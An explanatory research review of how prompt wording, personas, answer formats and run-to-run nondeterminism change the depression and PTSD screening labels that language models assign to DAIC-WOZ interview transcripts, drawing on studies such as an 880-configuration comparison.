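# How prompt wording and answer format change the labels language models give in mental health screening

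## How a language model turns an interview into a screening label

Mental health screening is a quick way to help decide whether a clinician should assess someone further. The person fills in a questionnaire or talks to an interviewer, and the result is positive or negative. A positive screen is not a diagnosis. In recent years, researchers have tried giving interview transcripts to a large language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, and asking it whether the person interviewed seems to have depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or some other condition. The model's positive or negative answer is a screening label.

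The label depends on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives for one judgement: the interview transcript, an instruction, and a rule about the form of the answer. Two teams can give the same model the same interview, phrase the instruction differently, and get opposite labels. Prompt sensitivity means that the output changes when the prompt changes, even though the interview stays the same.

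### The interviews and the answer key

Much of the research uses one family of recordings, which the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies (USC ICT) made while building a computer agent to interview people and detect signs of mental illness. USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database* describes the first release, DAIC-WOZ, which holds 189 sessions in which people talked to Ellie, an animated interviewer whom a human operator controlled from another room (hence WOZ, for "Wizard of Oz"). The sessions averaged 16 minutes, and the participants included US veterans and members of the public from greater Los Angeles. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) report in *DAIC-WOZ* that Ellie could draw on only 191 utterances, from questions about sleep to "uh huh".

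An extended release, E-DAIC, brings the total to 275 interviews. Software ran Ellie without an operator in the 86 additional interviews, according to USC ICT's *E-DAIC Depression Database*. DAIC-WOZ supplies the text of both speakers, but E-DAIC supplies only the participant's, so some teams run speech recognition over the recordings to recover Ellie's lines. Those lines can reveal something about the participant because her follow-up questions depend on the answers she gets. Burdisso and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier to separate depressed from non-depressed participants, once on the participants' words alone and once on Ellie's lines alone. Both did better with Ellie's lines. On the F1 score, a measure of classification performance that runs from 0 to 1, one kind scored 0.85 with the participants' words and 0.88 with Ellie's lines, and the other scored 0.72 and 0.84. Studies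 that use the same interviews therefore need to state which text the model received.

A model's depression labels are checked against the PHQ-8, a questionnaire each participant completed before the interview. It asks how often eight symptoms have bothered them over the past two weeks. An answer of "not at all" earns no points and "nearly every day" earns 3, so the highest possible total is 24. The usual cut-off for a positive screen is 10. *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) examined that cut-off in a telephone survey of 198,678 Americans. For PTSD, the corpora use another self-report questionnaire, the PCL-C, which is the civilian version of the PTSD Checklist. Ali, Fouda and colleagues (2024) used a PCL-C cut-off of 44 in *Leveraging Audio and Text Modalities in Mental Health* and counted 87 of the 275 participants as positive for PTSD and 86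 for depression. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, a study of 880 combinations of model and prompt choices, Lin (2026) found a correlation of 0.84 between PHQ-8 and PCL-C scores, which makes it hard to tell from these data whether a model has detected depression specifically.

The reference label in this set-up is a questionnaire score rather than a clinician's diagnosis, and the difference matters. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a meta-analysis comparing diagnostic interviews with the PHQ-9, which is the PHQ-8 plus a question on self-harm. With a cut-off of 10, the PHQ-9 correctly identified 85% of people with major depression and 85% of people without it. At those rates, a clinic that screened 1,000 people, 100 of them with major depression, would get 85 correct positives and 135 false ones. A model that reproduced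 the questionnaire's results perfectly would make the same errors.

Besides the PHQ-8 total, the corpus files include a binary flag for depression, which USC ICT defines as a total of 10 or more. Some flags contradict the totals beside them, so a study has to state which of the two it used. Ali and colleagues list 20 participants with a total of at least 10 and a negative flag, 15 in the older sessions and 5 in the newer. Lin, who worked from the totals, reports a mismatch for one participant in the older sessions and five in the newer. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, corrected "several" flags in E-DAIC. Lin and Ali and colleagues both count 86 positives out of 275 from the totals, but they disagree about the flags in the older sessions. The reason may be that Lin took those interviews from DAIC-WOZ and Ali and colleagues took theirs from E-DAIC,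 though neither paper checks this. A study that used the flags from a file with all 20 errors would count 66 positives instead of 86, and would mark a model wrong for labeling the other 20 participants as depressed, even though their own answers total 10 or more.

### One interview, step by step

Burdisso and colleagues print part of interview 381. Ellie asks about a diagnosis of depression, and the participant says it came at around age ten, after they had missed a lot of school. The participant then saw a therapist, a psychologist and a psychiatrist, but gave up therapy as a teenager because it did not seem to help. They report no disturbing thoughts now. The passage is clearly relevant to depression but contains almost nothing about the past two weeks, the period the PHQ-8 covers, so any score for it involves some guessing.

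Lin's published prompts show how such a transcript becomes a label. The prompt opens with a one-sentence description of the transcript, followed by the transcript. The wording, which states the task, comes next. In the plainest version, it is an instruction to complete the PHQ-8 on the participant's behalf, using only the interview. The answer format is then given as an instruction to reply with a single digit from 0 to 3. The prompt ends with one of the eight symptoms, such as "Feeling tired or having little energy." The program also starts the reply with "Answer:" so that the digit should come next.

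The model now computes a number, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to one. Lin's program takes the probabilities of the four permitted digits and rescales them to total 100%.

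Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives tiredness an 8% probability of 0, 47% of 1, 40% of 2 and 5% of 3. The most likely digit is 1, so the answer is "several days". Some scoring rules average over all four digits instead. The program repeats this for the other seven symptoms. If the eight answers are 1, 2, 1, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 1, the total is 9, one point below the cutoff of 10, so the label is negative.

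Other studies skip the questionnaire and ask the model whether the person is depressed, yes or no. This still sets an implicit cut-off at 50%, because the label is whichever word the model gives the higher probability.

Lin read the probabilities directly. More often, the software writes out a reply, and the temperature setting controls how it picks tokens. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. At temperature 1, it therefore draws tokens in proportion to the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the most likely token more strongly. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely token. This removes the deliberate randomness, but a commercially hosted model can still give different replies to the same prompt. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) documents this in detail.

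Prompts also differ in whether they include worked examples. A few-shot prompt first shows the model a few examples with their correct labels, while a zero-shot prompt shows none. Ali and colleagues tested their models zero-shot on all 275 interviews and tried few-shot prompts on three of them. A configuration is the full set of choices, including the model, wording, answer format, transcript version and scoring rule.

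### Measuring the labels against the questionnaire

Imagine that a configuration has scored 100 people, 30 of whom screened positive on their own PHQ-8. All the numbers here are invented.

| Total from the model | Questionnaire positive | Questionnaire negative | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| 10–14 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 5–9 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| 0–4 | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| All | 30 | 70 | 100 |

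With the cut-off at 10, the top two rows get a positive label. Sensitivity is the share of people positive on the questionnaire who get a positive label, here 24 of 30, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people negative on the questionnaire who get a negative label, here 54 of 70, or 77%. The share flagged is the percentage of all people who get a positive label, here 40%, although only 30% were positive on the questionnaire. These figures are realistic, since sensitivity and specificity average about 79%, and the best text-only result for depression that Ali and colleagues obtained, with the model DeepSeek R1, was 79.8%.

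The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well the scores rank people, regardless of the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen questionnaire-positive person has a higher score than a randomly chosen questionnaire-negative person, with a tie counting as half. The table allows 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs. If people in the same row are treated as tied, each of the 14 positives in the top row outranks 66 negatives and ties with 4, which counts as 66 + 4/2 = 68 pairs. Adding up all the rows gives 1,750 out of 2,100, an AUC of 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

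Suppose a new wording raises every total by 5 points. People's ranking doesn't change, so the AUC stays at 0.83. But the 28 people who had scored between 5 and 9 now reach the cutoff. The share flagged rises from 40% to 68%, sensitivity rises to 93% and specificity falls to 43%. A paper that reported only the AUC would show no difference between the two wordings.

The example also shows why two meanings of "sensitivity" need to be kept separate. Clinical sensitivity compares labels with the questionnaire, and higher is better, other things equal. Prompt sensitivity compares a configuration's labels with those from a different prompt, and a high value is usually a problem. The new wording raised clinical sensitivity but greatly reduced specificity, and the 28 labels it changed are an example of prompt sensitivity. The flip rate is the percentage of people whose label differs between two configurations,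 which is 28% here.

### Why a small change can flip a label

A uniform jump of 5 points oversimplifies the effect. The model's probabilities change first, and whether the label changes too depends more on how close they were to the point where the label switches than on how far they move.

If a language model answers a yes/no prompt with a probability of 52% for "yes" and 48% for "no", the odds of "yes" are 0.52/0.48, or 1.083. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is 0.08. Log-odds are useful here because they equal the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". The label is positive when they are above zero and negative when they are below it. If a reworded instruction lowers the log-odds by 0.2, they fall to −0.12, which corresponds to 47% "yes", and the label becomes negative. If the probability of "yes" had started at 95%, the same rewording would lower the log-odds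 from 2.94 to 2.74, which is still 94% "yes", so the label would stay positive. Changing that label would require lowering the log-odds by about 37 times the 0.08 that separates the first reply from zero.

Suppose a change to the prompt lowered the model's probability of "yes" by five percentage points for everyone. The people whose labels flipped would be those who started between 50% and 55%. The number of positive labels lost would therefore depend on how many people the configuration had placed in that range, which could be three in a hundred or thirty. A reader who sees only "yes" cannot tell a 52% case from a 95% one.

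The questionnaire route works the same way for each symptom. In the invented scores for interview 381, the model gave the tiredness item a 47% probability of the digit 1 and a 40% probability of the digit 2, a gap of only 0.16 in log-odds. A shift of 0.2 towards 2 would change the answer from 1 to 2, raise the total from 9 to 10 and make the label positive.

Evidence from outside screening fits this arithmetic. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge which of two answers was better on 500 tasks, then repeated the run unchanged at temperature 0. The outcome changed in 43% of the tasks where a separate run had found a tie, but in only about 5% of those with the two widest margins. These margins come from the judge's stated verdicts, not from log-odds, so they match the arithmetic only loosely. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) gives more direct evidence that small numerical differences between graphics processors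 could change the selected answer when the leading options had nearly equal logits. Such noise can be slight when probabilities are read directly. Lin re-ran 500 questionnaire totals in different processing batches and saw one decision change.

Why a rewording with the same meaning should move the logits at all is less settled. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a smooth mathematical function. Inside the network a prompt becomes a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which each layer transforms in turn. For two prompts whose hidden states lie close together, the change in the log-probability of a given next token is roughly the gap between those states times the slope of the function, which gives an upper limit:

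|change in log-probability| ≤ size of the slope × size of the gap

An image classifier tends to pull pictures of the same class together as they pass through its layers. If language models did this with prompts of the same meaning, the gap would shrink and the limit with it. Liu and Chu found the reverse: in Llama 3.2 3B the gap grew from near zero to about 70 across the layers. A high limit permits a large change without causing one, so this result alone explains less than it might seem to. Their steering experiment is better evidence. When they forced the gap to zero at a chosen layer, prompt sensitivity fell. (The log-odds is the difference between two log-probabilities, so a rewording that raised "yes" and "no" equally would still leave the label alone.)

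They also found that in nine of eleven models, the template, the fixed text around a question, accounted for more of the variation in logits than the question did. Those models were small, with at most four billion parameters, and most of the tests used multiple-choice questions. A 16-minute interview takes up far more of the prompt than a multiple-choice question does, so the template's share of the variation could well be different there.

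The closest medical parallel is *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), which put yes/no questions about chest X-rays to nine models that take images as well as text, then reworded the questions. The models' answers flipped at rates from 3% to 37%. For one model, MedGemma 4B, the study examined 158 flips using the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", the same quantity as the log-odds above. A single internal feature tracked how the question was framed. Removing its contribution recovered, on average, 45% of the margin lost when the question was reworded, but fully reversed only 15% of the flips.

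## Testing one instruction at a time on the same interviews

A researcher can measure how one instruction affects the labels by giving the same model the same interviews twice, changing only that instruction, and comparing the two labels for each person. The transcript, answer format, scoring rule, cut-off and the software that runs the model all have to stay the same. When Lin ran a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B with a different software library, a median of 21% of the screening labels changed, although the prompts were identical. Replacing manual transcripts with automatic ones changed a median of 5% of labels, and up to 37%. A team that tested a psychiatrist persona on one set-up and a plain instruction on another could easily mistake such changes for an effect of the persona.

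The comparison has to go person by person because totals can hide changes. If one wording flags 40 of 100 people and another also flags 40, but only 30 people are on both lists, the share flagged is the same even though 20 people have a different label. Using the same people for both wordings also removes chance differences between groups. If a team split 189 interviews at random and gave each half a different wording, the share of people who were questionnaire-positive could easily differ by 7 percentage points between the halves.

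### Paraphrase, policy change or chance

A label can change for three reasons when the prompt is reworded. First, the model may react to a paraphrase, which asks for the same judgement in other words. A good rater would return the same label, so this change counts against the model. Second, the new wording may change the assessment policy, meaning the rules for turning an interview into a score. If a participant never mentions appetite, an instruction to rate undiscussed symptoms as absent requires a 0, while an instruction to infer the answer permits a 1 or a 2, so a model that changes its label is following instructions. Third, the label may differ by chance, because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

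Outside mental health, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of rewording a prompt from random variation between runs. Their paper, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested language models that grade answers, dialogues and summaries. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Five runs of an identical prompt, with the temperature set almost to zero, gave a kappa of 0.89. Five versions of the prompt with the same intended meaning gave a much lower average, reported as 0.24 in the text and 0.40 in the breakdown by model. The paper does not reconcile the two figures.

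At a temperature of 0.7, however, labels from identical prompts agreed with a kappa of only 0.39. Sampling noise alone lowered agreement about as much as rewording did. Running each wording once at that temperature would not have shown whether rewording or sampling noise had changed the labels.

Some of the paraphrases may also have slightly changed the task. One prompt asked whether a response was "understandable" and its paraphrase asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend", but a response can be understandable without being quite clear or easy to comprehend. Human annotators rated whether pairs of prompts set the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100.

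### Why the same prompt can give two labels

One run per prompt may not be enough, even at temperature 0, because a model's answers can change between runs. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at 0 and the random seed fixed. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. Stability depended heavily on the task. The task closest in form to a yes/no screening prompt was a two-option question about whether a path ends where it began, and GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of its items. On college mathematics, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 50% of items. Answers tended to be less stable when replies were longer.

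Newer models still vary when the same prompt is repeated at temperature 0. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports that ten repeats matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures compare the full text of each reply, and labels usually vary less than text. On the path question, GPT-4o's ten replies were identical word for word for only 46% of the items, but the answers almost always agreed.

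The usual explanation is that computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), crediting researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab, adds that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The same batch would give the same result every time, but users can't control which other requests arrive with theirs. This fits Atil and colleagues' finding that results were repeatable when they ran Llama 3 8B on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations.

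As with rewording, the borderline cases are the ones at risk. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the token probabilities themselves vary negligibly near 0 or 1 but significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. Reading probabilities directly, as Lin did, avoids the extra randomness of sampling but doesn't remove this variation. Lin's repeated questionnaire totals differed by a median of 0.003 points and at most 0.68, on a scale of 0 to 24.

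*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how much clinical decisions vary between identical runs. The team had a language model make six yes/no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient to hospital, about each of 16 invented cases. They then repeated the whole procedure ten times without changing anything. At default settings, 8.7% of the pairs of identical runs gave different decisions, and the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. For the main model, 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision came out the same every time. At temperature 0, three of the four models run on the team's own computer stopped varying, while a commercially hosted model still gave different answers in 22 of 960 comparisons. Each case took five model calls, with later calls depending on earlier ones, so answers to a single screening prompt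 may well vary less.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also worked out how this background variation enters a flip rate. Suppose a person gets a positive label in a fraction *p* of runs with the old wording. Two such runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If the new wording gives that person a positive label in a fraction *q* of runs, then one run of each wording will disagree with probability

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = average of 2*p*(1 − *p*) and 2*q*(1 − *q*), plus (*q* − *p*)²

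If a new wording raises someone's chance of a positive label from 50% to 60%, identical runs disagree 50% of the time with the old wording and 48% with the new one, an average of 49%. The expected flip rate between the two wordings is 50%, only one percentage point (0.1²) higher. A flip rate therefore has to be compared with the disagreement between identical runs, and even one that barely exceeds it does not show that the wording had no effect. Repeated runs of both wordings would show the rise from 50% to 60% directly.

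### The 880 configurations

Lin's October 2026 study is the largest test of these choices on screening interviews. Lin pre-registered it, publishing the hypotheses and fixing the analysis code before comparing any model output with the questionnaire. The study used the 189 interviews in DAIC-WOZ and 11 models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral, Phi, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. The licences for the recordings required processing on a local computer, so all the models had openly available weights and between about 1 and 21 billion parameters.

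Each model received five wordings. Their key phrases are:

| Wording | Extract | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | "using the interview as your only source of information" | Complete the PHQ-8 for the participant |
| Clinician | "You are an experienced psychiatrist." | Rate the participant using clinical judgement |
| Evidence | "If a symptom was not discussed, rate it as 'Not at all'." | Count only what the participant explicitly reports |
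| Role-play | "Imagine that you are the participant in this interview." | Answer as the participant would |
| Inferential | "Use every available cue, including indirect ones" | Count hints such as word choice and avoidance |

Lin classes the evidence, role-play and inferential wordings as changes of assessment policy, and the clinician wording as changing only who is said to do the rating. The clinician wording may change slightly more than that, since it also mentions "clinical judgement", which the instrument wording does not. None of the five wordings is a pure paraphrase of another. The study therefore measures how much labels differ when developers make different reasonable choices, and Lin leaves open whether clinically equivalent paraphrases would produce as much disagreement.

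For each of the five wordings, the models rated the eight symptoms in three answer formats: digits, letters, and letters in reverse order. Lin scored each format in two ways, taking either the most likely answer or the average weighted by probability, which makes six configurations. The models also estimated the PHQ-8 total directly, again with two scoring rules, which brings the count to eight per wording and 40 overall. Lin ran these on the participant's speech alone and on the full dialogue, for 80 configurations per model and 880 across all models. Applied to 189 people, they produced 166,320 labels.

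The design tests every combination of choices, so many pairs of configurations differ in only one choice. For example, 176 pairs share the same model, format, scoring rule and transcript view, but one configuration uses the clinician wording and the other uses the instrument wording. The median share of labels that changed ranged from 7% for this change in wording to 21% for changing the rule about undiscussed symptoms. Lin added these comparisons after seeing the main results, so they are exploratory.

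No participant got the same label from all 880 configurations. One person with a PHQ-8 total of 5, well below the cut-off, screened positive in half of them. For 91% of participants, between 20% and 80% of configurations gave a positive label.

Unanimity was impossible because some configurations flagged everyone and others flagged no one, so its absence is less dramatic than it sounds. Requiring a decent AUC does not exclude such extremes, because AUC does not depend on the cut-off. All 80 configurations of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.76, yet at least one flagged no one.

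The probability that two randomly chosen configurations disagree about a person is more informative. If a share *p* of configurations flags someone, this probability is close to 2*p*(1 − *p*), the same formula as for disagreement between repeated runs. Averaged over participants, it was 44% for all configurations and 40% for the 540 with an AUC of at least 0.70.

How alarming that is depends on which configurations belong in the comparison:

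| Configurations compared | Number | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 880 | 44% |
| AUC at least 0.70 | 540 | 40% |
| Instrument or clinician wording, digits, symptom sums, weighted averages | 44 | 31% |
| AUC, sensitivity and specificity all at least 0.70 | 75 | 12% |

The third row is probably the fairest guide to what separate teams would get if each made conventional choices, because its configurations were chosen without using questionnaire results. The 12% in the last row is encouraging, but a team can find those configurations only if it already has questionnaire scores for some people. All four figures also mix changes of model with changes of prompt, so none of them measures the effect of an instruction alone.

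Lin then ran the locked procedure once on the 86 additional interviews in E-DAIC. There were 440 configurations because there was no full-dialogue view to test. Those with an AUC of at least 0.70 again gave conflicting labels to 40% of people. Five of the six pre-registered predictions that could be checked held up, compared with five of seven in the first set. The new interviews came from the same laboratory, and the models answered without writing out their reasoning first, so the results may not carry over to other clinics or to the strongest current models.

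### Keeping the interviewer's questions constant

Only one of Lin's two transcript views shows the model Ellie's lines, and Ellie's follow-up questions can give away the answer. Burdisso and colleagues trained a classifier on Ellie's lines. In the passage from interview 381, it relied on just four of her questions and ignored her question about the diagnosis. Most of her personal questions about mental health come in the second half of the interviews. Another of the group's classifiers had an F1 score of 0.84 with either all of Ellie's lines or just the second half, but 0.60 with just the first half.

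Watawana and colleagues found the same leak in ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews in which the interviewers were told to say as little as possible. One kind of classifier scored 0.98 from the interviewers' words and 0.79 from the participants'. Results on held-out test interviews were less consistent. In DAIC-WOZ, the same kind of classifier scored 0.53 from Ellie's lines and 0.68 from the participants' words.

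All these classifiers were trained on labelled interviews, so they could learn which questions accompany which label. The leak looks much weaker in models that receive only a prompt and no such training. With Ellie's lines alone, the median AUC across Lin's models was 0.59, slightly above chance and just below the 0.60 Lin had predicted. Still, switching from the participant's speech to the full dialogue changed a median of 11% of labels, more than the clinician wording did. If a study used one wording for the participant's speech and another for the full dialogue, its results therefore couldn't show which difference had changed the labels.

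Using the same view for both wordings solves that problem, but Ellie's questions could still affect the comparison. An instruction to use every available cue might lead a model to draw on her follow-up questions, while an instruction to count only explicit reports might not. In the full dialogue, part of the difference between the wordings could then come from Ellie rather than the participant. Running both wordings on both views would show whether this happens. Deleting Ellie's lines doesn't fully remove her influence, because the participant's replies can reveal what she asked. If a participant says they haven't gone to therapy since they were a teenager, the model can infer that Ellie asked about therapy.

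### Asking clinicians whether two versions are equivalent

Before blaming a model for changing its label when a prompt is reworded, a researcher has to show that the two versions mean the same thing. Researchers often use a similarity score as a shortcut, converting each text into a list of numbers and measuring how close the lists are. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can get a high score. The same problem applies to screening instructions, where adding "only" to "rate the symptoms the participant reports" changes which symptoms the model should rate.

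Alkaeed and colleagues instead required each version to imply the other, as judged by a program built for that purpose. "Severe chest pain" implies "chest pain" but not the reverse, so that pair would fail. A language model then checked the pairs that passed, and a clinical expert audited them.

A more direct test is whether people act differently on the two versions. Subasic and colleagues gave their reworded grading instructions to ten human annotators, who reached a kappa of 0.80, well above the models' figure. This is evidence that the rewordings were usable as paraphrases, although the annotators were freelancers grading text, not clinicians assessing patients.

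Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, ran such a test with physicians. They rewrote patient cases by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by making the patient sound more emotional or less certain. Three physicians read each version and answered three yes/no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, and needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The team then dropped the cases where the majority recommendation changed after the rewrite, which were 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the rewrite and the question.

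The models still changed their recommendations on the remaining cases. Their accuracy, measured against the physicians' original majority, fell by between 1.3 percentage points (MedGemma 27B) and 14.2 points (DeepSeek-R1-32B). The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but that figure is biased in their favor because the team had selected the cases on which they were stable. The models' losses are more informative, because the filter had removed the cases where a changed recommendation was most likely to be justified.

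The filter can keep a rewrite that altered the case, because a patient may sound somewhat worse without two of three physicians changing their answer from "no" to "yes". Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged recommendation does not prove equivalence. The filter can also discard a harmless rewrite. If each physician would say "yes" to a case with probability 0.7, whichever version they read, the majority of three says "yes" 78% of the time, and two separate panels disagree 34% of the time. Agreement between physicians was high in this study, which limits the problem. Agreement was much lower in an earlier study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), where the readers were medical students and kappa was between 0.2 and 0.4.

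These rewrites changed the description of the patient, but the method would also work for a screening instruction. Clinicians and the model could complete the PHQ-8 from the same transcripts under each wording, with different clinicians using each one. If only the model's totals changed, the model would be reacting to phrasing. If both sets of totals moved in the same direction, the new wording had probably changed the policy. Totals would show shifts that a yes/no recommendation hides, and having several clinicians use each wording would show how much they disagree when the wording stays the same.

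## Asking the model to answer as a psychologist, a psychiatrist or the patient

Prompts for mental health screening often begin with a persona, an instruction that tells the model who it is, such as "You are an experienced psychiatrist." Developers usually add one hoping for more expert judgements. But this example gives no rule for scoring symptoms, so its effect on the labels depends on what the model associates with psychiatrists.

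### What a role could change

The most obvious way a role could change the label is through vocabulary. A model asked to answer as a psychologist may write "anhedonia" where it would otherwise write "loss of interest". This could affect the label if the model writes out its reasoning first, since each new token depends on the text before it. It hardly matters if the whole reply is one digit.

A role could also change the base rate the model assumes, which is how common it thinks the illness is before it considers the interview. Psychiatrists mostly see people who have a psychiatric problem, so a model answering as one might assume a higher rate. As an invented example, say the evidence in an interview doubles the odds of depression. A base rate of 30% (odds of 0.43) would then become a probability of 46% (odds of 0.86), and a yes/no label would be negative. A base rate of 50% (odds of 1)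 would become 67% (odds of 2), and the label would be positive. A model's answers could follow this pattern even if it never calculates these probabilities.

The standard of proof is how probable the illness has to be for a positive label. A rater who lowers it from 50% to 40% would also flag people whose probability falls between the two, even if the base rate stays the same. You can't tell from the label alone whether the base rate or the standard of proof has changed.

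Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, describe such shifts as a change of frame, in which the instruction makes one judgement more prominent while the input stays the same. They gave models fixed pairs of sentences with instructions that stressed support, contradiction or missing information, and the models' labels shifted. The direction of the effect is harder to predict for "You are a psychiatrist" because, unlike those instructions, it doesn't name the judgement it favours.

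The effect of asking a model to be cautious is especially hard to predict, because a cautious clinician might flag more people to avoid missing an illness, or fewer to avoid false alarms. Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, had medical language models sort patients into self-care, routine care and emergency care. In one comparison, they asked the models to answer as either a "bold" or a "cautious" emergency physician. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B gave high-urgency labels to 72% of cases in the cautious role and 69% in the bold one. MedGemma-27B and the 8-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-o1 gave more high-urgency labels in the bold role.

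Even a role named without further detail may not have a fixed meaning for a model. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) reports asking Claude Opus 4.6 in three separate conversations to describe "the persona of a clinician" in a few keywords. The three lists shared words such as "empathetic" and "precise" but differed elsewhere, for example between "calm" and "patient".

Asking the model to answer as the patient changes the task. If someone describes sleeping four hours a night but insists they're fine, a psychiatrist might rate the sleep problem as severe, while the person would probably mark it low on a questionnaire. The PHQ-8 is a self-report questionnaire, so answering as the patient is closer to what the answer key records. An expert rating that differs from the patient's own score could be clinically better and still count as an error.

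Answering for a real interviewee is also different from playing an invented patient. In *The Average Patient* (2026), the prompt describes the model as "a person living with moderately severe depression" and then presents a screening questionnaire. That prompt states the severity, whereas a screening model has to infer it from the transcript, so a model could do one task well and the other poorly.

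### The psychiatrist and participant wordings

The best-controlled evidence on screening comes from Lin's pairs of configurations that differ only in wording. For each wording, the table shows the median percentage of people whose label changed compared with the questionnaire's own wording, with the interquartile range across comparisons in brackets.

| Wording | Changed at the cut-off of 10 | Changed when equal numbers were selected |
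|---|---|---|
| Experienced psychiatrist | 7% (2–13%) | 8% (6–15%) |
| Answer as the participant | 8% (2–14%) | 11% (7–17%) |
| Use indirect cues | 8% (2–17%) | 11% (7–20%) |
| Rate undiscussed symptoms as absent | 21% (8–35%) | 14% (8–23%) |

The last column is based on the 57 highest-scoring people under each configuration, matching the number who were positive on the questionnaire. This removes the effect of wording that simply raises or lowers everyone's score.

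The psychiatrist wording changed the fewest labels in both columns. Its 7% corresponds to changed labels for about 13 people, far more than the computational noise in Lin's repeated runs would explain. The difference from the participant wording is small, however. In the 86 newer interviews, the psychiatrist wording changed 6% of labels at the cut-off and the participant wording changed 8%, but both changed 10% when equal numbers were selected. These figures count changes in either direction, so they don't show whether a psychiatrist role makes a model stricter or more lenient.

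They also do not isolate the role, because the psychiatrist wording differs from the questionnaire wording in other ways. It mentions "clinical judgement", which could encourage the model to go beyond what the participant reports. It leaves out the instruction to use the interview as the "only source of information", and it asks the model to rate the participant rather than complete the form on the participant's behalf.

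The role's effect could be larger than 7%, because the role might lower scores while the mention of clinical judgement raises them, partly cancelling the effect. A cleaner test would add "You are an experienced psychiatrist." before the questionnaire wording and change nothing else.

The participant wording tells the model to imagine being the participant, but the symptom questions still refer to the participant in the third person, each asking how often "the participant" has been bothered by the problem. Asking "how often have you been bothered" might produce a larger effect.

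Both roles may also matter more when models write out their reasoning before answering. Lin's models wrote none, so a role could do little to change which parts of the interview they discussed.

### Roles tested on identical cases

A brief search found no study that gave one model the same interview transcripts with a psychologist role, a psychiatrist role, an assistant role and no role. The nearest recent test, by Abdullahi and colleagues, is in medical triage. They compared an emergency physician, an emergency nurse, a "helpful assistant" and no persona, changing only the "You are a ..." sentence in the prompt. They tested five medical models on 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack, and on 201 milder cases.

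The two medical roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points over no persona in the emergency cases, but often lowered it by about 10 points in the milder ones. Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that a persona acts as a prior that pushes the model towards certain decisions, and that it does not reliably add expertise.

A shift in how urgent the model assumes cases are could by itself produce this pattern. If a role changes the label from "routine" to "emergency" for ten of 100 patients who need emergency care and ten of 100 who need routine care, accuracy rises by ten points in the first group and falls by ten in the second. The model has become no better at telling the groups apart. A psychiatrist role could have the same effect in screening, so it might look helpful in a psychiatric clinic, where many people are ill, and harmful in the general population.

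An older comparison is closer to mental health, though it used social media posts. In *Supervised Learning and Large Language Model Benchmarks on Mental Health Datasets*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked four models whether Chinese posts showed a high or low risk of suicide. One prompt contained only the task. Another began with a sentence giving the model the role of a psychologist with professional experience, followed by the same task. This is a cleaner test of a role than Lin's because the prompts differ only in that sentence.

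GPT-3.5 flagged about 6% more posts when given the role. This can be calculated from the reported sensitivity and precision, which is the share of flagged posts that really are high-risk. Multiplying sensitivity by the number of high-risk posts gives the number of correct flags, and dividing that by precision gives the total number of flags. With the role, GPT-3.5's sensitivity divided by precision rose from 1.70 to 1.80.

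| Model | Sensitivity, without → with role | Precision, without → with role | Approximate change in posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 97.3% | 57.4% → 57.3% | +2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.2% → 96.1% | 52.0% → 53.3% | +6% |
| GLM-130B | 95.8% → 94.8% | 54.6% → 55.5% | −3% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 37.1% → 35.8% | 69.1% → 65.8% | +1% |

The changes are small, and some could be chance, because there were only 250 test posts. Only GPT-3.5 shows a clear gain in sensitivity.

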